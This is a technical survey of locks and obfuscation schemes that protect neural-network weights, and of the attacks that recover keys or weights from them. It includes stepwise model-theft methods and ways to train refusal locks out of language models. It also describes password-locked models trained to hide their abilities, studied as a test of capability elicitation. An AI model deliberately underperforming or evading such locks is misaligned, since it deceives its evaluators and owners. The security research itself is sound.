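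The attack in the table is clumsier because the thief picks a wrong key and retrains the whole network to work with it, which overwrites much of what made the network worth stealing. The thief doesn't need a key, so retraining on plain images would make more sense, and it would start from a higher accuracy in all three columns.

The key is also easy to leak. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 64 blocks of 4×4 pixels, so each of the 48 positions in a block has a series of 64 values, one from each block. Anyone who sees one picture before and after shuffling can match the series and recover nearly the whole key.

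### A gate in the middle of the network

*AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) builds the check into the existing layers of an already trained network. It divides the network into a *head*, which will detect the key, and a *tail*, which will classify the images. In the last layer of the head, called the *gate*, it selects the few neurons that respond least to ordinary images, such as 10 out of 256 in a ResNet-18.

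The key consists of two image-sized grids of numbers, a mask $m$ and an offset $o$. The user turns each image $x$ into

$$x' = m\times x + o,$$

multiplying and adding pixel by pixel. To make the key, the owner freezes the head and adjusts $m$ and $o$ until the chosen neurons give large outputs and the rest of the gate behaves as before. The owner then retrains the tail on a mixture of keyed images with correct labels and plain images with random labels. The tail learns to classify properly when the chosen neurons are active and to give nonsense when they are not.

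On six networks, accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the original with the key and fell to between 14% and 35% without it. ResNet-18, for example, dropped from 92.00% to 90.63% with the key and to 21.70% without it. Authorized runs took at most 4.5% longer. The gate has to sit well before the output, because one network still scored 77.93% on plain images when Cai and colleagues left only two convolutional layers in its tail.

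They also tried to steal the key. In one test the thief has 100 images both before and after keying, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences. Using this average as the key gave 42% accuracy on one network and 48% on another, and having 500 pairs hardly changed that. But subtraction is the wrong calculation, because it ignores the multiplication by $m$. Suppose a pixel has the values $a_1$ and $a_2$ in two plain images and $b_1$ and $b_2$ after keying. Then

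$$m=\frac{b_1-b_2}{a_1-a_2},\qquad o=b_1-m\,a_1,$$

and two pairs are enough to recover the key wherever the pixel differs between them. Rounding, or the noise that Cai and colleagues add as a defence, would force the thief to fit a line through more pairs, which is still easy.

In another test, the thief has labelled images but has never seen a keyed one. The thief freezes the stolen network and trains a substitute key. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, this brought ResNet-18 to 71.13% accuracy. The largest network Cai and colleagues tested was a ResNet-50 that sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, with 74.54% accuracy under the real key. A substitute key trained on 2% of the data (1,000 images) reached 66.54%, eight points lower. This contradicts their claim that a thief would need at least half the training data to get within ten points of the original, a requirement they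 call prohibitive.

Fine-tuning the whole network on other datasets weakened the lock but did not fully remove it. After training on STL10, which has mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 48.74% on plain CIFAR-10 images. When fine-tuned on traffic signs, the same network scored 98.04% on them, so the lock may not stop a thief who wants the network for a different task. None of these runs tested the most obvious way to remove the lock, which is to retrain the whole network on plain CIFAR-10 images with the right labels.

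### Passports between the layers

*Passport layers* place the secret deeper in the network. After a convolution, an image network usually multiplies each filter's output by one number, the scale, and adds another, the shift. Training normally sets both, and the file stores them. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, left them out of the file and calculated them from a secret passport:

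$$\gamma=\mathrm{Avg}(W*P_\gamma),\qquad \beta=\mathrm{Avg}(W*P_\beta),\qquad \text{output}=\gamma\,(W*X)+\beta.$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $W$ its filters and $*$ convolution. The passport is the pair $P_\gamma$ and $P_\beta$, two arrays that pass through the same filters as the image. Avg takes the mean of each filter's output, so every filter gets its own scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. To make the passports, Fan and colleagues fed 20 pictures through an already trained network and, at each layer, used the feature maps of one picture chosen at random.

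The filters therefore have to pick out useful patterns in images and also turn this particular passport into scales and shifts that suit the following layers. A wrong passport gives wrong scales. Suppose a filter responds to whiskers with an output of 2 and its proper scale is 0.5, so the next step should receive 1. If a false passport gives a scale of −0.3, the result is −0.6, which the usual activation function (ReLU) cuts to zero, and the evidence of whiskers is lost. The same happens to many other filters in every passport layer.

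The signs of the scales matter most. When Fan and colleagues flipped more than half of them at random, most of their networks lost most of their accuracy. They also used the signs to store a message from the owner, with plus for 1 and minus for 0. During training, a filter with scale $\gamma_i$ and required sign $b_i$ adds a penalty of

$$\max(0.1-\gamma_i b_i,\ 0),$$

which vanishes only when the scale has the right sign and is at least 0.1 in size. With the correct message, AlexNet, an older image network, scored 90.89% on CIFAR-10. With a few letters wrong it scored 82.83%, and with a completely different message 11.44%.

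Honest users lost little accuracy or speed. A passport ResNet-18 reached 94.62% accuracy, against 94.85% for an ordinary one, and took about 10% longer to run. Random passports reduced accuracy to 10%. Only one of the three arrangements that Fan and colleagues describe locks the network, however. In the other two, the owner keeps the passport and hands out a copy that runs without it, so the passport serves only to prove ownership.

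The researchers tested the lock against a thief who has all the training data, freezes the weights and trains the scales and shifts directly. The thief's best accuracy was 84% for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18, and the researchers concluded that no false passport could restore the original accuracy.

### Passports that nobody issued

Four years later, *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) overturned that conclusion with a better attack. This attack also left the stolen weights frozen and trained the scales and shifts. An attacker has few of these values to find. For example, one layer of the ResNet-18 in the paper had only 64 scales.

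The earlier attack got stuck because a scale that starts with the wrong sign has to pass through zero to reach the right one, and ordinary training rarely takes it across. Chen and colleagues added a small helper network that takes in all of a layer's scales $\gamma$ together and corrects them:

$$\gamma''=\gamma+W_2\,\phi(W_1\gamma+b_1)+b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is a simple activation function and $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are new weights for the thief to train. This gives each scale many more routes across zero. The corrected scales don't depend on the image, so after training the thief can store them as ordinary constants and throw the helper away.

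The attack brought a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers to 92.11% accuracy using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, compared with 94.81% under the genuine passport. With 10,000 images that the owner had not used for training, it brought a ResNet-18 to 92.17%, compared with an original 93.12%. The attack was less effective on Caltech-256, a harder collection with 256 kinds of object, where it restored a network with ten passport layers to 47.85%, compared with an original 55.43%.

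The most informative result is on CIFAR-100, where the attack used 1,000 images, ten per class, and reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with the original 75.05%. Training the scales without the helper gave 53.91%. Nobody could train such a network from scratch to anywhere near 70% on ten small images per class, so nearly all of the attack's accuracy must have come from the stolen weights.

Most later passport designs guard against forgery with *hash functions*, which turn any input into a short string that is easy to compute but practically impossible to work backwards from. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) hashes the owner's passport and trains the network's signs to match the result. A forger would then need a passport that both works and hashes to the right string. The method also hides each customer's identity in a separate passport, so the owner can check licences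 without retraining. But the customer's copy runs without any passport.

Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, compare five passport methods and find that only their own controls several users' copies offline, on the users' own machines. They use a *chameleon hash*, a function for which only the holder of a secret key can find different inputs with the same output. The owner can then issue a different passport with each customer's copy, all matching one signature. An extra connection in each passport layer makes the scales depend more strongly on the passport.

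A hash is useful in a dispute about who owns a model, because it stops a forged passport from being accepted as the owner's. It doesn't stop a thief who only wants the model's answers, because that thief can train the scales as Chen and colleagues did, without a passport. In *CHIP*, protection against such a thief has to come from the extra connection.

### Locking a finished vision model

The locks described so far all need training. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, presented by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, shows how to lock a finished model by editing a few of its weights by hand, without training data. The user unlocks the model by pasting a small *trigger patch* into a corner of each picture.

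The lock has two parts. The *detector* is a filter with randomly chosen weights, which hardly responds to ordinary pictures. The owner uses an optimization program to find a patch that makes it respond strongly. The *disruptor* spoils the model's answers unless the detector's signal arrives to cancel it. In the simplest version, the disruptor sits in the last layer, which adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the score of each class. The owner replaces the original biases $b$ with random ones, $r$. If $g$ is the strength of the detector's signal when the patch is present, the owner also sets the weights that read this signal to $c=(b-r)/g$. With the patch, the last layer adds

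$$r+g\,c=r+(b-r)=b,$$

which is the original bias. Without the patch the signal is zero and the layer adds $r$. Say the original bias for "cat" is 0.2, its replacement is 9 and the signal is 4. The new weight is then (0.2 − 9)/4 = −2.2. A picture with the patch gets 9 − 8.8 = 0.2, and a picture without it gets 9, which may make the model answer "cat" whatever the picture shows.

This version doesn't suit models that find objects in a scene, because part of their output may depend on a region without the patched corner. For these models, Sutton and colleagues use a *squeeze-and-excite block*, a common component that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels. The averages carry the detector's signal to every part of the image.

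The locks were tested on two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and VGG-16) and two object detectors (SSDLite and Faster-RCNN), with 40 or 50 random lock detectors per layer tested. The unlocked models performed close to the originals in most cases, though Faster-RCNN lost some performance. The lock detector's position also matters, because very early layers have too few features for a reliable detector, and late layers need a patch so large that it covers much of the picture.

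Sutton and colleagues prove two limits on how often an ordinary picture sets off the detector by accident. The first applies before the owner has chosen the detector. Let $d$ be the number of features the detector reads, $V$ their total variance over ordinary pictures, $\mu$ their average and $T$ the threshold for a response, which must be larger than $\|\mu\|$. For a random detector and a random picture,

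$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\frac{V}{2(T-\|\mu\|)^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{d+1}\left(\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d+1)/2)}\right)^2\approx\frac{V}{d\,(T-\|\mu\|)^2}.$$

The symbol $\Gamma$ stands for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $d$. A 3×3 filter over 256 channels reads 2,304 features. If $V$ is 100 and the threshold is 10 above $\|\mu\|$, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.04%. The second limit applies to a detector already in place and uses only a count of false alarms on test samples. If 2,000 independent samples cause no false alarms, this limit guarantees a rate below about 4.3%, and more samples lower that figure. In the staining tests, which use the same kind of detector, no ordinary picture produced a stronger response than the trigger.

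These guarantees show that ordinary pictures won't unlock the model by accident, but they don't cover someone who edits it. Sutton and colleagues argue that a thief can't recover the original bias without knowing $g$. But the file contains both $r$ and $c$, and $b=r+g\,c$, so the thief needs only one more number to recover all 1,000 biases of an ImageNet classifier. A thief could try each of the 2,048 signals that the last layer of a ResNet-50 reads with a range of values for $g$, and check the accuracy on a few hundred labelled pictures, without training anything.

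Two customers could do it faster. Sutton and colleagues suggest giving each customer a different lock on the same model, which is cheap because it needs no retraining. Comparing two such files would show where the owner had edited them. It would also give

$$r_1+g_1c_1=r_2+g_2c_2,$$

which for an ImageNet model is 1,000 equations with two unknowns.

Sutton and colleagues deliberately present the simplest lock, and recommend that owners combine several detectors and disruptors and disguise them. This would make the lock harder to find, though how much harder depends on the disguise. An appendix to *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) extends the method to a network that generates faces and to a Vision Transformer. The transformer lock sits in an additional block, built to look like the others. A standard ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so a thief who found 13 could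 infer that one had been added and try to delete it.

The appendix also includes tests of whether the detector still responds to its trigger after pruning and fine-tuning, and a theorem showing that false alarms remain rare after small changes to the weights. These results matter to an owner who wants the lock to survive a legitimate update. They are little evidence of protection against theft, because the detector can survive in a model that has learned to work without it.

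### Approved kinds of data

In *non-transferable learning*, the missing piece is a whole type of input. Lixu Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2022). They train a model to do well on one approved kind of data and badly on others, even where an ordinary model would cope with both. The approved kind might be photographs as opposed to drawings, or pictures that carry a particular patch, in which case the patch works as a key. Training minimizes

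$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{approved}}-\min(\beta,\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}})\cdot\min(\beta',\ \alpha' D).$$

The first term is the ordinary training error on approved data. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$ is the error on the other data, and because it is subtracted, training tends to increase it. $D$ measures how far apart the two kinds of data lie in the network's internal features, and training tends to increase it too. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ weight these two terms, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ cap them. Without the caps, training could keep lowering the total by increasing the error on the other data, at the expense of accuracy on the approved data.

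In tests on handwritten digits and photographs of objects, training a network to work only on approved data often reduced its accuracy on other data to about the level of guessing, with little loss on the approved data. If the owner doesn't know what data a thief will use, a second network can generate artificial examples of other data by distorting approved data.

Ziming Hong and colleagues found a way to undo the training in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024). They noticed that these models also fail on slightly distorted approved images, in much the same way as on forbidden data. A thief can therefore distort a few approved images in various ways and train the model to give the same answers as it does for the clean versions. This raised accuracy on the forbidden data by up to about 72 percentage points, using a tenth of the approved data and no forbidden data.

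In *Jailbreaking Non-Transferable Barriers via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025), Yongli Xiang and colleagues attacked these models without changing their weights. They trained a separate program to make forbidden images resemble approved ones while keeping their content. With 1% of the approved data, the attack raised accuracy on forbidden images by up to 55.7 points. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model that the owner keeps on a server. Hong, Xiang and Liu also built NTLBench (2025), a common benchmark for these protection methods, and found that existing methods lack robustness against attacks.

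### Secret phrases for language models

For a language model, the key can simply be a phrase in the prompt. *SudoLM* (2024), by Qin Liu and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions on a restricted subject, such as medicine, when the prompt contains a secret key and to refuse otherwise. *Identity Lock* (2025), by Hongyu Su and colleagues, locks a model's main functions behind a greeting that includes the model's name. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the prompts begin with the greeting and have normal answers, while the other 10% lack it and have refusals.

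*Identity Lock* is meant to protect a model that stays on a server from someone who steals a customer's access credentials. An outsider who can only send prompts has to guess the phrase, which is not hard when it is a greeting built from the model's name. A thief with the weights could also train the refusals away. Both teams worked mainly with open models of around ten billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading models.

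The passport idea has also been applied to language models, but to prove ownership. *SEAL* (2025) hides a secret matrix in the LoRA corrections of fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion weights. A counterfeit matrix had to be more than 60% similar to the genuine one before the model performed well enough to pass the ownership check. Cai and colleagues suggest that AuthNet could work on text, with small changes of wording as the key, but they tested it only on images.

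### What a thief can do with 1,000 examples

In all of these designs the file contains everything the model has learned, and the key only determines whether the network uses it. Three sets of experiments happen to include an attack with 1,000 labelled images, which allows a rough comparison:

| Lock | Right key | Wrong or no key | After the attack | What the thief trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, 4×4 blocks (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 20.0% | 45.5% | The whole network, to accept a new key |
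| AuthNet (ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 in 20 groups) | 74.5% | 14.0% | 66.5% | Only a substitute key |
| Passports (AlexNet, CIFAR-10) | 90.2% | about 10% | 84.2% | Only the scales and shifts |
| Passports (ResNet-18, CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | about 1% | 70.1% | Only the scales and shifts |

(The wrong-key figures for passports come from Fan and colleagues' networks, the rest of those two rows from Chen and colleagues'.)

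Pixel shuffling looks much stronger than the other locks in the table, but it is the only one that was tested against the clumsy attack. In the other tests, the attackers left the network unchanged and trained a replacement for the key, which recovered most of the accuracy. Pixel shuffling would probably do much worse against the 2,304-weight layer described earlier. None of the three papers reports how accurate a new network trained on the same 1,000 images would be. For the first row, it might well be as accurate as the repaired copy.

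A thief can also attack the gate itself. In AuthNet the key mainly raises the outputs of a few neurons, and a thief who finds them could raise those outputs permanently. Cai and colleagues consider a thief who finds the gate and trains one extra layer in front of it. As a defence, they spread 150 gate neurons over three layers, which lowered accuracy with the key to 83.16%. Against this defence, the attack reached 29.4% accuracy with a tenth of the training data and 72.06% with half of it. They do not report the attack's accuracy against the ordinary version with a single gate.

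Other researchers also test locks less severely than watermarks. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten earlier surveys of model protection and found that most covered only attacks on marks that prove ownership.

For language models, the most direct test comes from research on safety evaluation, not theft prevention. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether evaluators could uncover abilities that a model hides. They trained models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good worked answers, without the password, was often enough to restore the full ability, and it sometimes restored other abilities locked with different passwords.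 When the researchers had no worked answers and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still often succeeded.

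## Splitting a model between protected and unprotected hardware

*Split inference* keeps the weights outside the TEE disguised at all times, whereas the locks described so far leave complete, working weights in ordinary memory while the model runs. An ordinary graphics processor multiplies by the disguised weights, and a TEE on the same machine uses a small secret to correct the results. A thief who copies everything on the graphics processor has to undo the disguise without the secret.

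The TEE is usually too small or too slow to run the whole model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory for the kind of TEE found in phones and about 128 megabytes for Intel's first version. Newer server TEEs have gigabytes, but ordinary processors are still far slower than graphics processors at the arithmetic models use. Some TEEs extend to the graphics processor (see the next section), but mature support is mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server chips, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Early split designs ran only the most sensitive layers in the TEE and left the rest readable outside it.

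### Disguise, multiply, correct

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Let $X$ be the input to a layer, an $m \times n$ table with one row per token, and let $W$ be the layer's weights, an $n \times n$ table. Each column of $W$ produces one output number per token, and computing $XW$ takes $mn^2$ multiplications. The remaining operations, such as activation functions, involve few weights and little arithmetic, so the TEE can handle them.

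A protected layer then runs in three steps:

1. The TEE turns $W$ into disguised weights $\widetilde W$ and releases them to the graphics processor.
2. The graphics processor computes $X\widetilde W$.
3. The TEE applies a correction $\mathcal R$, which depends on its secret, so that $\mathcal R(X\widetilde W)=XW$.

The corrected result goes into the next layer, and the process repeats. Without the TEE, the first layer's output is wrong, and the error grows in later layers.

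### The price of a random mask

The safest way to disguise the weights $W$ would be to add a table $R$ of random numbers to them. Given the layer's input $X$, the graphics processor would return $X(W+R)=XW+XR$, and the TEE would subtract $XR$. But $R$ is as large as $W$, so computing $XR$ takes as many multiplications as computing $XW$. As *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* points out, the TEE might as well run the layer itself. The TEE can't compute $XR$ in advance, because $X$ depends on what the user types.

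Practical schemes therefore use disguises with enough structure that the correction takes little computation. The same paper reduces seven published schemes to four basic disguises. The table compares the computation these require with that of a random mask, for a layer with 768 rows and columns, as in BERT. The last column names some of the schemes, which date from 2022 (Soter) to 2025 (TSQP and LoRO).

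| Disguise | Released weights | TEE's correction | Multiplications or divisions per token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | $W+R$ | Subtract $XR$ | 589,824 | None |
| Change 1% of the weights | $W+S$ | Subtract $XS$ | About 5,900 | NNSplitter changes far fewer |
| Rank-one mask | $W+vq^{\top}$ | Subtract $(Xv)q^{\top}$ | 1,536 | LoRO, with a slightly higher rank |
| Scale the columns | $WD$ | Divide each column | 768 | Soter, TSQP |
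| Shuffle the columns | $W\Pi$ | Put them back in order | 0 | TransLinkGuard |

In a rank-one mask, every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers, $v$. The TEE multiplies the input by $v$ once and reuses the result for all the columns. A rank-$r$ mask combines $r$ such lists and takes $r$ times as much computation to remove.

Even a correction that needs little computation adds delay. The paper's prototype took 923 milliseconds to run one protected block of BERT under ArrowCloak, a scheme that combines shuffling, scaling and a rank-one mask. The graphics processor's work took 6 milliseconds, moving data between it and the TEE took 390, and the TEE's own work took 527. The prototype was written in Python and passed its data through network-style sockets, so better engineering would surely lower these figures.

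### Locking by shuffling

TransLinkGuard (2024) shuffles the weights of a language model so that the model works only if the data arrives in a matching order. Saini and colleagues describe how this works in a layer of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Each layer has two secret orders, written as matrices $\pi$ and $\rho$. Multiplying the data by $\pi$ shuffles its columns, and multiplying the weights by $\pi^{\top}$ on the left shuffles their rows to match. The two shuffles cancel:

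$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\top}W)=xW.$$

Most of the layer can therefore run on the graphics processor without the TEE. The exception is the layer's last matrix, $W_3$, whose rows are in the order $\rho$. Its input $a$ arrives unshuffled, and only the TEE has the information needed to rearrange it.

If the TEE simply returned $a\rho$, anyone could compare it with $a$ and read off the order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask $m$ before shuffling. The graphics processor computes

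$$(a+m)\rho\cdot\rho^{\top}W_3=aW_3+mW_3,$$

and the TEE subtracts $mW_3$. It then puts the result into the order that the next layer expects. CoreGuard (2025), by several of the same researchers, is also meant for language models on customers' devices. Liu and colleagues count both among the schemes that rely mainly on shuffling and scaling.

*SLIP* (2024) uses matrix decomposition instead. It splits each weight matrix into two parts that add up to the original. The TEE keeps the part that holds most of the model's value but takes little computation, and the graphics processor gets the rest, $W^D$. As in TransLinkGuard, the TEE hides the input $a$ behind a mask $r$:

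$$W^D(a+r)-W^Dr=W^Da.$$

The TEE then adds the contribution of the part it kept. Without the mask, anyone who saw enough of a layer's inputs and true outputs could solve for the weights as a set of simultaneous equations. *SLIP* presents the method as provably secure, with no loss of accuracy and little delay. *ShadowNet* (2020), an early scheme for image networks, already used similar masks.

In both schemes, the TEE needs a correction for each random mask, $mW_3$ or $W^Dr$, and computing it for a fresh mask takes a full multiplication by the weights. *SLIP* computes the correction in advance, but a mask hides its input completely only if the TEE never reuses that mask.

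### Columns that keep their direction

Shuffling and scaling have a weakness that a small example can show. Suppose that the owner has fine-tuned a public checkpoint, and that one layer has three columns of three weights each:

| Column | Public checkpoint | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 2) |
| b | (0, 3, 2) | (−1, 3, 2) |
| c | (−3, −4, 1) | (−3, −4, 2) |

Each column is an arrow in three-dimensional space. The TEE multiplies the private columns by the secret numbers 3, 2 and 0.5, then releases them in the order b, c, a. Multiplying by a positive number changes an arrow's length but not its direction, and shuffling changes only the order of the arrows. The thief can therefore compare their directions with those of the columns in the public checkpoint, usually by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1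 for opposite ones.

| Released column | Public a | Public b | Public c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 6, 4) | 0.00 | **0.96** | −0.37 |
| (−1.5, −2, 1) | −0.33 | −0.41 | **0.98** |
| (12, 3, 6) | **0.98** | 0.42 | −0.60 |

The thief can read the secret order from the table. Comparing lengths then gives estimates of 2.08, 0.53 and 3.07 for the secret multipliers, close to the real 2, 0.5 and 3. Dividing by these estimates nearly recovers the private weights, including what the owner added by fine-tuning. Matching is easier with real columns, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers, because unrelated arrows in so many dimensions are almost always close to right angles.

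In *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security, 2025), Pengli Wang and colleagues turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper examined five widely used defences and found that all preserved directions. ArrowMatch uses the directions to undo the shuffling, then fits the column lengths with training data that the thief labels by querying the protected model.

### A shared mask

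The same paper proposed ArrowCloak as a remedy. ArrowCloak turns the arrows before releasing them. The TEE forms one mask vector $v$ for the layer by adding up random multiples of the private columns. Each column $w_i$ then gets its own secret multiplier $p_i$ and its own amount $q_i$ of the mask:

$$\overline w_i=p_iw_i+q_iv.$$

Finally, the TEE shuffles the columns. To correct the graphics processor's output it reverses these steps:

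$$Xw_i=\frac{X\overline w_i-q_i\,(Xv)}{p_i}.$$

The TEE computes $Xv$ once and uses it for every column. Across all of BERT's protected layers, removing the mask takes 0.2% of the arithmetic that the TEE would use if it did the multiplications itself. For a layer of 768 by 768 weights, the secret is about 3,000 numbers, or 0.5% of the number of weights.

In the example, adding up the three private columns gives the mask $v=(0,0,6)$. With the same multipliers as before and mask amounts of 20, 10 and 15 for columns a, b and c, the TEE would release (12, 3, 126), (−2, 6, 64) and (−1.5, −2, 91), in shuffled order. All three are now closest in direction to public column b, so matching by direction fails. In the tests in *Game of Arrows*, ArrowMatch did hardly better against ArrowCloak than a thief who couldn't see the weights at all.

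### Noise from a short list

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues attacked split inference another way, through the masks on the inputs. The weakness stems from the memory and time needed to compute $mW_3$. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, $W_3$ takes up 224 megabytes in the number format the TEE needs, more than many TEEs can hold. Multiplying by it takes over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token for the model's 32 layers. With fresh masks, their test system took 187 seconds to produce the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt.

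The obvious shortcut is to do the multiplications in advance. The TEE stores $K$ noise vectors $n_1,\dots,n_K$ along with their products $n_iW_3$, and makes each new mask by adding up random multiples of them:

$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_in_i,\qquad mW_3=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,(n_iW_3).$$

With ten stored vectors, the first token took 3.61 seconds and the memory needed per layer fell to about 0.7 megabytes. A TEE with 128 megabytes could store at most about 56 vectors per layer.

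Masks made in this way are much less random than they look. If the TEE stored only two vectors, every mask would lie in one flat plane, whatever multiples it chose. With ten, every mask lies in the same ten-dimensional part of a space that has 14,336 dimensions. A thief who controls everything outside the TEE can exploit this:

1. The thief sends the TEE zeros in place of the real data $a$. The TEE returns $m\rho$, which is nothing but shuffled noise. A dozen or so replies are enough to find all the directions that the noise can take.
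2. From these directions, collected as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the thief builds a filter, $C=I-QQ^{\top}$, which turns any such noise into zeros.
3. The thief sends a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. After filtering, the reply matches one column of $C$, and the number of that column shows where the TEE's shuffle moved the 1.
4. Repeating step 3 for every position gives the complete order $\rho$, and with it $W_3$.

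Applying the same procedure to the TEE's output reveals the order for the next layer, and so on through the model. Recovering one layer's secrets in the 8-billion-weight Llama took about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. Saini and colleagues found that the attack also scaled to a model with 405 billion weights. They tested their own implementation of a TransLinkGuard-like system, not a commercial product.

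The attack requires the thief to send false data to the TEE, so a TEE that checked the graphics processor's work might detect it. Soter and TSQP do this by mixing in test inputs whose answers the TEE already has. But Soter makes these tests from ten stored vectors too. Saini and colleagues recovered the ten-dimensional space of the tests by collecting two batches of data from the TEE and finding the directions common to both. A thief who knows that space can answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

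The flaw is in how the TEE generates noise, so disguising the weights better wouldn't fix it. *MirageNet* (2026), from the month before, adds decoy filters to image networks and shuffles their channels, but its TEE still relies on noise computed in advance. Each design that does this needs to be tested against this attack.

### Finding the shared direction

In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak appeared, Liu and colleagues broke it with an attack called ArrowRevelio. ArrowCloak turns every column by a different amount, but always toward or away from the same vector $v$. In the example, the third number in each released column is far larger than the other two, which reveals the mask. In a real layer $v$ can point anywhere, but singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the direction in which a large set of columns varies most.

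The thief then ignores that direction and compares what is left. Without their third numbers, the released columns are (12, 3), (−2, 6) and (−1.5, −2), and the public ones are (4, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −4). The correct pairs have cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.95 and 1.00, and no wrong pair is above 0.25. After matching the columns, the thief finds the multiplier $p_i$ and the amount of mask that best fit each pair, and removes both. This recovers columns a and b exactly, but column c comes out as (−3, −4, 1) instead of (−3, −4, 2). Its third number is hidden under the mask, so the thief takes it from the public checkpoint and loses that part of the owner's fine-tuning.

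A strong mask is easier to find. If $\lambda$ measures the strength of the mask and $\delta$ that of everything else in the layer, the angle $\theta$ between the estimated direction and the true one satisfies

$$\sin^2\theta\le\frac{2\delta}{\lambda}.$$

Under mild conditions, the ratio $\delta/\lambda$ also shrinks as layers get wider, so larger models should be easier to attack. In the three models Liu and colleagues measured, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

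In tests on six combinations of model and task, the attack matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns correctly. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The lowest agreement came from an image classifier, which scored 90.78%, compared with 92.37% for the original. The rebuilt BERT scored 91.86%, slightly above the original's 91.63%. A rebuilt image generator, fine-tuned to draw emoji, drew the same main subjects as the original but differed in details such as accessories and background patterns. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT and used no training data or queries to the protected model.

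### Why a hard problem didn't make ArrowCloak secure

ArrowCloak came with an argument that nobody could undo it in a reasonable time. The argument compared it to *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem on which cryptographers have built many encryption schemes. In LWE, someone publishes a table $A$ of random whole numbers and a list

$$b=As+e \pmod q,$$

where $s$ is secret, $e$ is a list of small random errors, and "mod $q$" means that the numbers start again from zero on reaching $q$. The task is to find $s$. Without the errors this would be a routine set of simultaneous equations. With them, researchers believe that it is hard for suitable choices of the numbers.

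Pengli Wang and colleagues noticed that they could write their own scheme in a similar form:

$$\underbrace{W_{\text{public}}}_{b}=\underbrace{W_{\text{released}}}_{A}\cdot\underbrace{(\text{matrix that undoes the disguise})}_{s}+\underbrace{(W_{\text{public}}-W_{\text{private}})}_{e}.$$

They concluded that finding the secret matrix was an LWE problem and therefore hard. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't follow.

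The most basic flaw is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to start from an arbitrary LWE problem and show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. The ArrowCloak argument starts from the scheme itself and shows only that it can be written in a form that resembles LWE. This doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because a hard problem can have easy cases. Factoring is hard in general, for example, but 35 is easy to factor.

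The arithmetic also contains a mistake. LWE uses whole numbers, so the designers multiplied each matrix by a large factor $\Delta$ and rounded. On the right-hand side, the product of two scaled matrices is too large by a factor of $\Delta^2$, while the left-hand side is too large by a factor of only $\Delta$, so the equation no longer holds, even modulo $q$.

Finally, in LWE, $A$ is completely random and the errors are independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights, and the secret matrix has a special structure. ArrowCloak's designers checked that the differences between public and private weights looked like the bell-shaped noise that LWE often uses. All 73 protected layers in BERT passed this check, but ArrowRevelio still matched every column. Liu and colleagues also built a model whose differences were bell-shaped by design, and the attack matched 99.91% of its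 columns.

A scheme with a faulty proof may still be hard to break. In July 2026 the designers of a rival system, MOSAIC, had also found a flaw in the LWE argument, but they didn't test whether anyone could recover the weights, and it took an actual attack to settle that question.

### Many schemes, one formula

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* dealt with the cheap disguises all together. However many times an owner shuffles, scales and masks, the result has the form

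$$\widetilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi,$$

where $S$ changes a few weights, $L$ is a low-rank mask, $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ shuffles them. The reason is that two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, two scalings to a single scaling, and two low-rank masks to one of somewhat higher rank. Repeating the same disguises therefore adds little.

This general form leaks in the same way as its parts. Each released column still comes from only one original column. $S$ leaves nearly all of the column's numbers unchanged, and $L$ affects the column in only a few directions. An attack called Collapse uses these leaks to remove all four disguises.

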